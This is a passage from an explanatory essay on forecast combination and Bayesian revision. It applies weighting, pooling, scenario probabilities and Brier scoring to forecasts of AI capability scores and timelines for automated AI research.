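The economists John Bates and Clive Granger published the formula for w in 1969. They showed that the best combination of two unbiased forecasts never has a larger expected squared error than the better of the two, and usually has a smaller one. In their example, a combination of two forecasts of airline passenger numbers was more accurate than either forecast alone. A forecast that is clearly worse than the other can therefore still be worth including if it makes different mistakes.

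In later studies, simple averages often did better than weights estimated from past errors. James Stock and Mark Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. The main explanation is that the best weights are unknown, and estimating them from a short record adds an error of its own. If the forecasts' errors follow a normal distribution and n past forecasts are available, the expected squared error with estimated weights is

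V × (1 + 1 / (n − 2))

where V is the squared error with the ideal weights. Equal weights have a fixed cost, which is small when the two forecasts are about equally good. The table shows how long a record the forecaster needs before estimated weights are expected to win, when the better forecast has an error of 3 points and the errors are independent.

| Error of the weaker forecast | Ideal weight on the better one | Past forecasts needed |
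|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.74 | 6 |
| 4 points | 0.64 | 14 |
| 3.5 points | 0.58 | 44 |

The running forecast is for sixteen months ahead, and reasoning models had existed for two years when the forecaster made it. That is enough time for one complete forecast of that length and part of another, which is too little data to estimate weights. A forecaster should start from equal weights and change them only for a reason that would have been convincing before seeing the numbers, such as scores on a benchmark having reached their ceiling.

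Equal weights can give related indicators too much combined influence. If five benchmark indices and one compute projection each get a sixth of the weight, benchmarks count five times as much as compute just because more organisations publish them. It is better to average the related indices first, then combine that average with the compute projection.

### Rival causes need separate scenarios

All of this assumes that the indicators are noisy estimates of the same number. Suppose instead that one indicator implies 7 points a year and another implies 27. Seven is half the present trend, and could be right if the recent gains came from a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning that is nearly complete. Twenty-seven is roughly the rate for the whole frontier if METR's figure for Anthropic applied to it, and could be right if AI is speeding up research and continues to. The record at the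 end of 2027 would be 176.3 in the first case and 202.8 in the second.

The average of the two scenarios is 17 points a year, which gives a record of 189.5. If each scenario has an error of 3 points, the chance that the record falls within 5 points of 189.5 is about 0.3%. A forecaster who used the average would be predicting an outcome that is very unlikely under either explanation.

A better forecast keeps both scenarios and gives each a probability. If the forecaster puts 70% on the slow scenario and 30% on the fast one, the chance of a record above 190 is about 30%. Someone who averaged the two rates with the same weights would get 13 points a year and conclude that the old trend was more or less intact. With the same error of 3 points, they would put the chance of passing 190 at about 3%, which is much too low for anyone who has to prepare for that outcome.

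Intermediate outcomes are also possible. AI might speed up research moderately, or the gains from reinforcement learning might fade while something else replaces part of them. The forecaster can add a middle scenario, but should do so because there is a plausible way to get there, not because it is the midpoint of two numbers.

The same choice comes up when combining probabilities. Suppose one model gives a 2% chance that the record will pass some threshold and another gives 50%. Linear pooling averages the probabilities, which gives 26%. Logarithmic pooling takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds here are 1 to 49 and 1 to 1, so the pooled odds are 1 to 7, a probability of 12.5%.

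Linear pooling suits a forecaster who thinks one of the models is right but doesn't know which. Logarithmic pooling suits two models of the same process that draw on different evidence, because a confident low probability from either one pulls the result down. But it can fail badly when a model is overconfident, since a single probability of zero makes the pooled probability zero. With equal weights, it also merges the separate peaks for the rates of 7 and 27 into one peak at 189.5, which the forecaster should avoid. Neither method corrects for errors the models share.

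### Benchmarks and real work

An indicator can be precise and independent and still measure the wrong thing. For example, in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do on real research tasks, and that the gap is growing. He uses data on how AI agents perform inside OpenAI and Google.

In his main comparison, Naam finds that AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates derived from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds, using the internal data, that AI 2027, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, overstates the length of real tasks more than a hundredfold.

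The published results allow a rough check of his OpenAI figure. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents complete on their own, both for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and for those that would take four to eight. The last two rows of this table come from placing each result at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale and drawing a logistic curve through the two points, as METR does with many more.

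| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| 50% time horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% time horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October value at 80% matches Naam's 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because reaching 80% requires extending the curve far below two hours. If agents had completed 30% of the longer tasks instead of 35%, the estimate would have been 36 minutes. Still, Naam's figure is the right order of magnitude.

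Naam's claim about slow growth depends much more on the success rate. On the same data, the 50% horizon doubled every five months, close to the roughly four months that METR's benchmark suggests, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents improved a lot on long tasks but kept failing on some short ones. Those failures may have little to do with length, since a researcher may have asked for something ambiguous or impossible, or a tool may have broken. If 15% of requests fail for such reasons, agents have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Removing that 15% would roughly double the October horizon, to just over half an hour. Naam has already adjusted for such problems and says that his conclusions hardly change. That is true of the size of the gap, because the benchmark-based estimate for OpenAI would still be about 16 times too long if the horizon were half an hour.

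Naam gets that benchmark-based estimate of 8.8 hours, which is 33 times 16 minutes, by applying the rule that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. The longest 80% horizon he quotes from METR's chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 15 times 16 minutes. The rest of the 33-fold gap comes from extrapolation.

Part of the fifteenfold gap may come from differences in whose working time is counted. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam acknowledges that a specialist could finish some of the same tasks up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know their own code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as a much longer one at METR. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would reduce the gap to 1.5-fold. But OpenAI refers only to the time a human would need, so outsiders can't tell how much of that factor applies.

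The Google figure can't support a claim about growth because Google published a chart for only one period. Google's safety report on *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) does support Naam's broader view, since it finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI has automated some parts of the work. METR found roughly a doubling at Anthropic over a similar period, so the companies may differ.

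A more general reply to Naam is that a gap in level matters less than a gap in growth rate. Todd points out that METR rated its tasks for messiness and found that AI did worse on the messier ones but improved at a similar rate. If growth rates are similar, a 33-fold gap is five doublings, or a delay of about 20 months at the benchmark's pace. But none of METR's tasks was as messy as original research, and Naam replies that real-world horizons are growing more slowly. His evidence for that covers only June to October, at the success rate where growth looks slowest.

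OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks its researchers chose to delegate, and that choice can change. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this may explain part of the improvement. The effect could be large because agents' success rates vary widely by task. They completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. If researchers delegated only these two kinds of task, and monitoring rose from 20% to 50% of the total, average success would rise from 36% to 52% even if the models did not improve. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists broader categories for August to October, with success rates ranging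 from 69% for communication to 43% for building research infrastructure.

The bias could equally hide progress. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers handing over higher-level and longer work than before. Harder requests within the same range of hours would keep the success rate down. The report also states that an AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded and that the analysis left out uncertain cases. The median researcher's daily computation, at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October, so some of the higher success may come from more inference compute.

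Agents can be very useful long before they reach 80% success on their own, because people supervise them. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a larger survey, the median respondent thought keeping the agents for three months was worth giving up 40% of the team's staff. These are the opinions of employees at the company that makes the agents, and Todd notes that METR has found software engineers greatly overestimating how much AI speeds them up. Still, these opinions show why a 16-minute horizon is a poor guide to how much work gets done.

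For other purposes, 80% is too lenient. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objected in May 2026 that 50% was a low bar for drawing such strong conclusions about Claude Mythos, and that there were no data at 95% or 99%. If an undetected mistake can ruin a months-long training run, a company needs reliability at those higher levels before it removes the human.

### The same indicators for two questions

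Naam has shown that benchmark horizons are a poor measure of real research work. His argument says very little about the ECI record, which depends on benchmarks and nothing else. The forecaster can build this into the weights by splitting each indicator's error into its own uncertainty and the uncertainty of converting it into the quantity in question. If the two are independent, their squares add up:

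total error² = indicator error² + conversion error²

In an invented example of forecasting the ECI record, the ECI trend has an error of 4 points and needs no conversion. Internal task data also have an error of 4 points, and converting success on office tasks to benchmark scores adds an independent error of 8 points. The squared errors are 16 for the trend and 4² + 8² = 80 for the task data. Weighting each indicator by the inverse of its squared error gives the ECI trend 80 / 96, or 83%, of the weight.

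For a forecast of when AI will automate most AI research, the ECI trend is precise to within half a year, but nobody knows which score corresponds to automation, and that adds an error of 3 years. The internal data are noisier, with an error of 1 year, but they measure something closer to automation, so the uncertainty about how they relate to it adds only 1.5 years. The total squared errors are 9.25 for the ECI trend and 3.25 for the internal data. Weighting each indicator by the inverse of its squared error reduces the ECI trend's weight to 26%. The indicators and the quality of their data are the same as in the earlier forecast, so the weight changes only because the forecast is about something different.

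The choice between capability indices works the same way. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model acts over many steps), while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's index for signs that AI is speeding up its own development. For the running forecast, Epoch's index gets more weight because the forecast question names it.

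Epoch's own trend therefore gets most of the weight in the running forecast. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is also relevant, but it shares so much with Epoch's index that it counts as only a fraction of an independent estimate. METR's pooled speed-up is less direct because it comes from a different index. Time horizons should get little weight because their intervals are wide and they convert only loosely to ECI points. The success rates inside OpenAI should get almost none. A forecaster asked about automated research should nearly reverse this order.

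### A forecast with three anchors

The AI Futures Project faced the relevance problem when it revised its model in August 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, which it defines as an AI so capable that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model projects effective compute forward. It uses three indicators, or anchors, to determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires: METR's time horizon, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies) and revenue.

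The original anchor was the time horizon. It is easier to measure than uplift and reflects coding ability more directly than revenue does. But nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Researchers also disagree about how sharply horizons will accelerate as effective compute grows, and different answers lead to very different forecast dates.

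Lifland and colleagues added coding uplift for these reasons. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the excess over 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The excess therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

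The calculation's weak point is its starting value, which comes from surveys and judgement. Anthropic's staff estimated it at 4 on average in April 2026. A METR study found a value between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought its sample biased the result downwards. Starting from 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lower limit, the same calculation takes almost nine doublings and ends in spring 2030. Coding is also only part of research. Todd calculates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because progress also needs compute.

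Revenue and uplift are the newest kinds of evidence in the mixture. Revenue reflects what customers find worth paying for, and Todd calls it his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Richard Hanania, who is on the opposite side of the debate and regards AI as a normal technology, also prefers market indicators in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*. The AI Futures version fits an exponential curve from ECI scores to the annual revenue of the leading AI company, which has so far risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecaster then has to guess how much that company would earn once it had an Automated Coder. Revenue also changes with profit margins and with the share of its chips a company uses to serve customers, neither of which indicates how well its models write code.

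Each of the three authors chose his own weights. The post says that uplift gets the most weight because its target value is clearest and its growth is closest to exponential, but it gives no percentages. The model then combines the anchors by linear pooling (a weighted mixture), so a late date from one anchor remains possible in the forecast. The AI Futures Project had already stopped relying mainly on time-horizon forecasts when Naam criticised them.

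All three anchors gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues regard as somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the anchors all use the same projection of effective compute, and the revenue anchor takes ECI scores as its input. Lifland and colleagues also chose the parameters for all three. They admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing. If the anchors' errors had a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the three together would provide only as much evidence as 1.25 independent anchors.

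The weights also matter less than the other judgements in the forecast. Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland used the same model and anchors, but after adjusting for what the model leaves out, Kokotajlo's median date is November 2027, Halstead's is January 2029 and Lifland's is January 2030. This 26-month spread comes from the parameters each of them chose and how much each allowed for errors in the model. When the anchors agree with one another, no choice of weights could produce a spread that large.

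## Revising the forecast

The baseline of 185.6 assumes that the ECI record keeps rising by 14 points a year. METR's report gives reason to doubt that assumption, but it concerns a different index and a single company, so the forecaster can use Bayes' theorem to translate its evidence into ECI points. The forecaster lists the possible rates of progress, writes down what to expect under each, judges how probable the report was under each, and computes new probabilities. The forecaster can't tell from this calculation whether the list included the right hypothesis, so that needs a separate check at the end.

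### Four hypotheses

The running forecast uses four rates for the period from September 2026 to the end of 2027. One is the existing trend. Two are faster, by the factors METR found for all developers (1.4) and for Anthropic alone (1.9). The fourth is half the existing trend, which could happen if the gains from reinforcement learning run out or chips become scarce. The probabilities throughout the example are illustrative.

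| Hypothesis | Points a year | Record on 1 July 2027 | Record at the end of 2027 | Probability in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged trend | 14 | 178.5 | 185.6 | 60% |
| Moderate speed-up (1.4 times) | 19.6 | 183.2 | 193.0 | 20% |
| Large speed-up (1.9 times) | 26.6 | 188.9 | 202.2 | 5% |
| Slowdown | 7 | 172.8 | 176.3 | 15% |

Weighting the four end values by their probabilities gives 186.5, about a point above the baseline. The July column is there so that the forecaster can't later decide that the favoured hypothesis had predicted whatever happened.

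Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains that the absolute slope of an ECI trend has no meaning, but that a relative change in slope does indicate faster or slower progress. A forecaster can therefore multiply Epoch's trend by a ratio measured on Anthropic's index, but can't carry over a number of points from one index to the other.

Nobody could have written down the table's figures of 1.4 and 1.9 in September, because they come from the report that the forecaster is about to use as evidence. A list made in September would have had "somewhat faster" and "nearly twice as fast" instead. Filling in the numbers afterwards does little harm as long as the probabilities are the ones the forecaster would have given in September, which is why the large speed-up gets only 5%.

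### Likelihoods and the result

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true. Here the evidence is that METR, an outside team, found Anthropic's scores rising about twice as fast as before, without faster growth in training compute. The likelihood can be estimated by imagining a hundred worlds in which the ECI record keeps rising by 14 points a year, and judging in how many of them METR would still publish such a report. Twenty seems reasonable, since Anthropic may be catching up after a slow start, or its index may favour the tasks it trains for. The figure might be 50 with a moderate speed-up across the frontier, 80 with a large one, and 10 with a slowdown. Even a large speed-up might not produce the report, because METR might have got too little data, or the speed-up might have happened at other companies.

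The redactions should bring the two numbers, 0.2 and 0.8, closer together. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes one sceptic's complaint that the report "is missing too much", and METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate needs far more concrete evidence. Someone who had read the full report could justify a wider gap between the numbers than someone who has to trust METR's account.

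| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged trend | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.120 | 44% |
| Moderate speed-up | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.100 | 36% |
| Large speed-up | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 15% |
| Slowdown | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 5% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.275 | 100% |

Each posterior is the product divided by the total of 0.275. The average forecast rises from 186.5 to 190.2. The unchanged trend is still the most likely of the four hypotheses, but the combined probability of the two faster ones rises from 25% to 51%.

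The chance of a very high record changes more than the average does. If each hypothesis has an error of 3 points, the chance of a record above 195 rises from 10% to 24%. The whole forecast also becomes slightly less precise, with its typical error growing from 6.8 points to 7.3, because the report moved probability towards a hypothesis far from the others.

The likelihoods are guesses, and the easiest to dispute is the 0.2 for the unchanged trend. Halving it to 0.1 gives a forecast of 191.5, and raising it to 0.35 gives 189.0. A 3.5-fold difference in this likelihood therefore changes the forecast by 2.5 points, which is less than the error of any single hypothesis.

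### If the report is only about Anthropic

OpenAI set ten of the 13 reasoning-model records in Epoch AI's table up to June 2026, and Anthropic set one, so Anthropic's pace may have no bearing on the public record. Suppose the forecaster gives that a 50% chance. If the pace has no bearing, the report is equally probable under all four hypotheses and does not change their probabilities. If the report's overall probability is 0.275 whether or not it is relevant, the posteriors are halfway between their values before the report and their values if it were certainly relevant, at about 52, 28, 10 and 10%. The forecast is then 188.3 instead of 190.2. With a 25% chance that the report is relevant, the forecast is 187.4.

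Epoch's published scores allow a rough comparison of the two leading companies.

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (February 2024 to September 2025) | 12.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 (to June 2026) | 22.4 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 Pro (April 2024 to October 2025) | 15.2 | GPT-5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra (to September 2026) | 18.4 |

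Anthropic's pace rose by a factor of 1.7 and OpenAI's by a factor of 1.2. Each rate depends on just two noisy scores, and choosing other models would change the rates, but the difference is in the direction a sceptic would expect. The difference also helps reconcile METR's result with the slower growth that Naam found in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which used little or no data from Anthropic.

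Still, the record is the highest score by any company, so a company that improves faster than all the others will eventually set every record. In Lee's September figures, Anthropic's best released model was 2 points behind Astra. If Anthropic gained 26.6 points a year and everyone else gained 14, it would catch up in about two months, and the record would then rise at Anthropic's pace. Leads are usually short anyway. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that leaders held it for a median of about seven weeks.

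There are also signs from a second company. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has both rated "High" for AI self-improvement and released to outside users. The rating describes a capability, though, and OpenAI could give it without measuring any speed-up.

The running forecast stays at 190.2. The likelihood of 0.2 for the unchanged trend already allows for Anthropic being a special case, so halving the revision as well would count that possibility twice. A forecaster who had set the likelihoods with only Anthropic in mind should use 188.3.

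### The scores since then

Four days after METR's report, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives it an ECI of 174, a new record, and puts the previous best, GPT-6 Astra, at 169. The running forecast has Astra at 167, from a different edition of the index. Epoch had just replaced the index's statistical method with a Bayesian one to get better-justified margins of error (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The change moved scores for models stronger than GPT-4 by about 1 point on average.

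Subtracting the 2 points by which Astra moved puts Fable 5.2 at about 172 on the forecast's scale. (Assuming that the new edition stretches all distances above GPT-5 equally gives 171.5.) The four hypotheses predicted these records for 9 November:

| Hypothesis | Predicted record on 9 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slowdown | 168.3 |
| Unchanged trend | 169.6 |
| Moderate speed-up | 170.6 |
| Large speed-up | 171.9 |
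| Claude Fable 5.2, converted | about 172 |

Sixty-seven days is too short a time for the striking match with the large speed-up to mean much, and Bogaart and colleagues call the score "just one data point". If Astra's score and Fable 5.2's each have an error of 1.5 points, a gain of 5 points is only about twice as likely under the large speed-up as under the unchanged trend. Interpolating between Epoch's published ranges for September and January suggests that about 90% of new records on that date should fall between 164 and 174.

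Multiplying the November posteriors by these new likelihoods gives 192.2, but it counts some of the evidence twice. As thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, one of the unreleased models METR had examined. METR's 1.9 therefore already reflects most of what makes Fable 5.2 good. The new information is that one of those models has now taken the public record, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's pace doesn't matter for that record.

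The higher starting point also raises the forecast, whatever the slope. Under the slowdown hypothesis, the record would have reached 172.8 in July 2027, and Fable 5.2 came within a point of that almost eight months early. Starting from the new record of 172, even the old rate of 14 points a year gives 188.0 by the end of 2027. Using the 5 November posteriors with the same starting point gives 192.0. The forecaster should record 192.0 as a separate revision with its own date, and leave 190.2 on record as the response to METR's report.

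Tim H (2026) argues in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that scores in the new edition depend on how perfect benchmark results are handled. The S-curve behind the index never reaches 100%, so a perfect score has to be replaced with a slightly lower one. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, using 99.9% instead of 99% raises the implied capability by 11 points. The index combines dozens of benchmarks, so the effect on it should be far smaller, but it is greatest for the strongest models, which are the ones the forecast is about.

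### When the list is wrong

Posteriors always add up to 100%, even when every hypothesis is bad. Suppose the four likelihoods had been 0.002, 0.005, 0.008 and 0.001. The posteriors would be the same as before, because they depend only on the ratios between the likelihoods. But the products of prior and likelihood would add up to 0.00275, so the evidence would have had about a 1 in 360 chance under the listed hypotheses.

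That total deserves as much attention as the posteriors because it measures model surprise, or how improbable the observation was according to everything the forecaster had considered. In the actual calculation it is 27.5%, which is not low enough to be concerning.

As a precaution, the forecaster can include a hypothesis called "something else", with a prior of 5% and a likelihood of 0.1 for any particular finding. Its posterior is 2% with the actual likelihoods for the other hypotheses and 66% with the tiny ones. In the second case, the forecaster knows to stop calculating and consider what explanation is missing.

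The running forecast's list arguably omits two possibilities. Progress might keep accelerating through 2027 if each generation of models speeds up work on the next, but all four rates on the list are constant. Companies might also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown. The slowdown hypothesis covers that possibility only loosely, since an agreed pause could keep the record rising at well below 7 points a year.

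### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project had a much bigger surprise. In August 2026 it reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replaced those forecasts.

The forecasters first converted METR's finding into a quantity their model could predict, the AI-attributable acceleration. METR's estimates imply a pace of about 2 times the old one with AI's help and 1.2 times without it, so they use an acceleration of roughly 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2). Even their most aggressive model, Daniel Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November 2026. This acceleration was also five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which many readers had considered far too fast.

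Lifland and colleagues revised a forecast of when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human researchers in the world without any AI. The model produces thousands of simulated paths to that point, each with different assumptions. They did not change the assumptions, but kept only the paths on which the acceleration in November 2026 matched METR's estimate. Half of the remaining paths reach an SAR by February 2027.

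They then required the paths to match an acceleration of 1.2 in May as well. This moved the dates later, because many paths that reach 1.7 in November grow too fast to have been at 1.2 in May.

They also compared the filtered model with several simpler methods.

| Method | Arrival of an SAR |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, matched to 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
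| Growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | late 2027 |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | mid-2028 |

Research taste is the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Most of the simpler methods ignore the speedup from further automation, which makes their dates too late. The self-reports may be too optimistic, which would make the last date too early.

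All the forecasters now expect an SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65%. In August, Kokotajlo had given an SAR before 2029 a 50% chance. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement quoted by thezvi. METR's report was the main reason for the change, though the forecasters mention others.

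Finally, they looked for the fault in the model. They considered wrong parameter values and a wrong structure, but reached no strong conclusion. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) had put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous model did, in large part because it assumed smaller research speed-ups before that point. That assumption looks suspicious in hindsight, because METR's finding is about an early speed-up of this kind, at a company where people still direct the research.

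### The risk in filtering a surprised model

Discarding the paths that disagree with an observation correctly applies Bayes' theorem if the model is right. But an observation that had a probability of less than 4% under the model is a reason to think the model may be wrong.

A filter can attribute the surprise only to causes included in the model. Suppose part of the acceleration at Anthropic came from a one-off improvement in training that METR mistook for the effect of AI. A model with no term for such improvements can fit the 1.7 figure only if AI systems are already very good at research, which implies further acceleration. The filter would then forecast an early date because of a temporary gain.

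People can also check the surviving paths' other predictions. In the median path, AI systems had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. If the researchers who work with these systems disagree, the filter has probably kept paths that have the right speed but explain it incorrectly.

Measurement error causes a different problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model predicted 1.25 for November with a typical error of 0.25, which gives about a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. If METR's estimate of 1.7 also has an error of 0.25, the best combined estimate corrects it to about 1.5. A filter that keeps only paths close to 1.7 treats METR's figure as exact. But the correction relies on a prediction that was just far off, so a forecaster might reasonably run the filter at both 1.5 and 1.7 and compare the resulting dates.

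Fewer than 400 of the 10,000 simulated paths would pass the filter, mostly because several uncertain parameters happened to have extreme values. Forecasters usually think much harder about the middle of a range than about its ends. One of the uncertain parameters is how sharply time horizons will accelerate. METR noted in January 2026 that there was little data on this. After filtering, this parameter can matter even more.

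The simple extrapolations are a partial safeguard. The research taste extrapolation is a simplified version of the model. It gives July or September 2027 instead of February because it leaves out further automation and usually starts from a lower level of research taste. The extrapolations of automation levels and self-reported uplift extend observed trends and give still later dates. But most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so they offer little protection against errors in that evidence. Thezvi agrees with the direction of the revision but still puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

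### When to shift and when to widen

Evidence that a forecast was too high or too low is a reason to shift it. If the evidence shows only that the method is less reliable than the forecaster thought, the forecaster should widen the range and leave the centre where it is.

Redwood Research published a good example of a revised forecast. The author had expected time horizons on software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify to be about 4 times as long as those on METR's suite, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. He knew exactly which assumption had failed, so he could replace the number and work out what followed, including faster progress for the year. He also thinks a factor well above 100 is plausible, so the corrected figure needs a wide range.

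The case for widening a forecast's range is clearest when several curves fit the past equally well. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's task results and finds four such growth curves. With a straight-line trend, time horizons reach 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033 (95% interval). With a quadratic curve, they do so between July 2028 and March 2032. Either curve alone gives a range of two to four years, but a forecaster who doesn't know which curve is right needs a range of more than five.

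Widening the forecast makes extreme scores more likely even though the central number stays the same. If the running forecast is a bell curve centered on 190.2, raising its typical error from 7 points to 10 roughly doubles the chance of a record above 200, from 8% to 16%, and of one below 180, from 7% to 15%. Someone preparing for a very high score would have to take that increase seriously.

The AI Futures revision calls for both a shift in dates and wider ranges. METR's evidence points towards earlier dates, so the shift is justified. But the outcome had a very low probability under the model and has no agreed explanation, so the model's ranges were also too narrow, and the filtering step does not correct that.

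### Revisions that should have come earlier

Before any new evidence arrives, the average of the possible revised forecasts must equal the current one. In September the forecaster implicitly gave a report like METR's a 27.5% chance, and it would raise the forecast to 190.2. The other 72.5% has to balance this, so the absence of such a report should lower the forecast to 185.1:

0.275 × 190.2 + 0.725 × 185.1 ≈ 186.5

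A forecaster who is sure that next month's evidence will raise their estimate by 4 points has no reason to wait for it. The information behind that revision is already available and belongs in the forecast today.

Thezvi criticizes the people who changed their minds in November, writing that many of these updates were months overdue. Anthropic's own documents had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more about six weeks earlier, and then at about 1.7. He asks why anyone needed METR's staff to confirm what the companies were already saying about themselves.

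Some of the evidence was older still, published before the forecaster's first estimate on 3 September. In May, METR had faulted Anthropic's risk report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. In July, Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every economic model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output. Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree with him. Still, the two publications together might have justified a probability above 5% for a large speed-up.

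In the running example, part of the revision could have come sooner. Suppose the likelihoods of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 cover both Anthropic's September claim and METR's confirmation of it, and the claim alone has likelihoods of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. These second values are closer together because a company chooses its own tests and decides what to publish. The claim alone would have accounted for a little over half of the total revision, moving the forecast to 188.5 in late September. METR's report would have added the remaining 1.7 points.

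The criticism is partly right, but it goes too far if it implies that METR's report should not have changed forecasts at all, because the report drew on data that the public couldn't see. More such evidence is likely because, according to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff access similar to that of its employees. A forecaster who already expects METR's next report to show a further speed-up should raise the forecast now.

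## Judging revisions by their record

The running forecast rose from 186.5 to 190.2 after METR's report and to 192.0 after Claude Fable 5.2. Both revisions followed Bayes' theorem, but the likelihoods were guesses, and a forecaster who overrates every piece of news can also apply the theorem correctly. The outcome on 31 December 2027 will be a single data point, so forecasters who want to know whether they revise well need questions that resolve sooner and a record of how their probabilities changed before those questions resolved.

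### Scoring short-term questions

A suitable question is whether the ECI record, measured on the September 2026 scale, will be above 180 on 1 July 2027. Assuming an error of 3 points around each of the four July predictions, the September probabilities imply a 41% chance that it will, and the November probabilities imply a 59% chance.

The usual way to mark such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

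Brier score = 2 × (1 − f)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave to the answer that turned out to be correct. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 2, and 50% always scores 0.5. (Some writers leave out the factor of 2.) If the record passes 180, the September forecast scores 0.70 and the November forecast 0.34. If it doesn't, the two scores swap. Either way, one question can't show whether the revision was wise or lucky.

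Forecasters get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 59% and reports it expects a score of 0.48. Reporting 90% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.68, which is worse than the score expected from reporting 50%.

Forecasting tournaments often score each day's forecast and take the average, so the timing of a revision matters too. If the record passes 180, a forecaster who stays at 41% until 5 November and then moves to 59% averages 0.42 over the 301 days from 3 September. Making the same move six weeks earlier would have lowered the average to 0.37. If the record falls short of 180, moving earlier results in a worse score.

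Dozens of questions are better than one, but questions with correlated errors add little, just as correlated indicators do. If the errors on ten questions about ten benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the ten questions are worth about 1.8 independent ones. Questions about training compute, chip supply or revenue would add more than further benchmark questions.

### Movement and uncertainty

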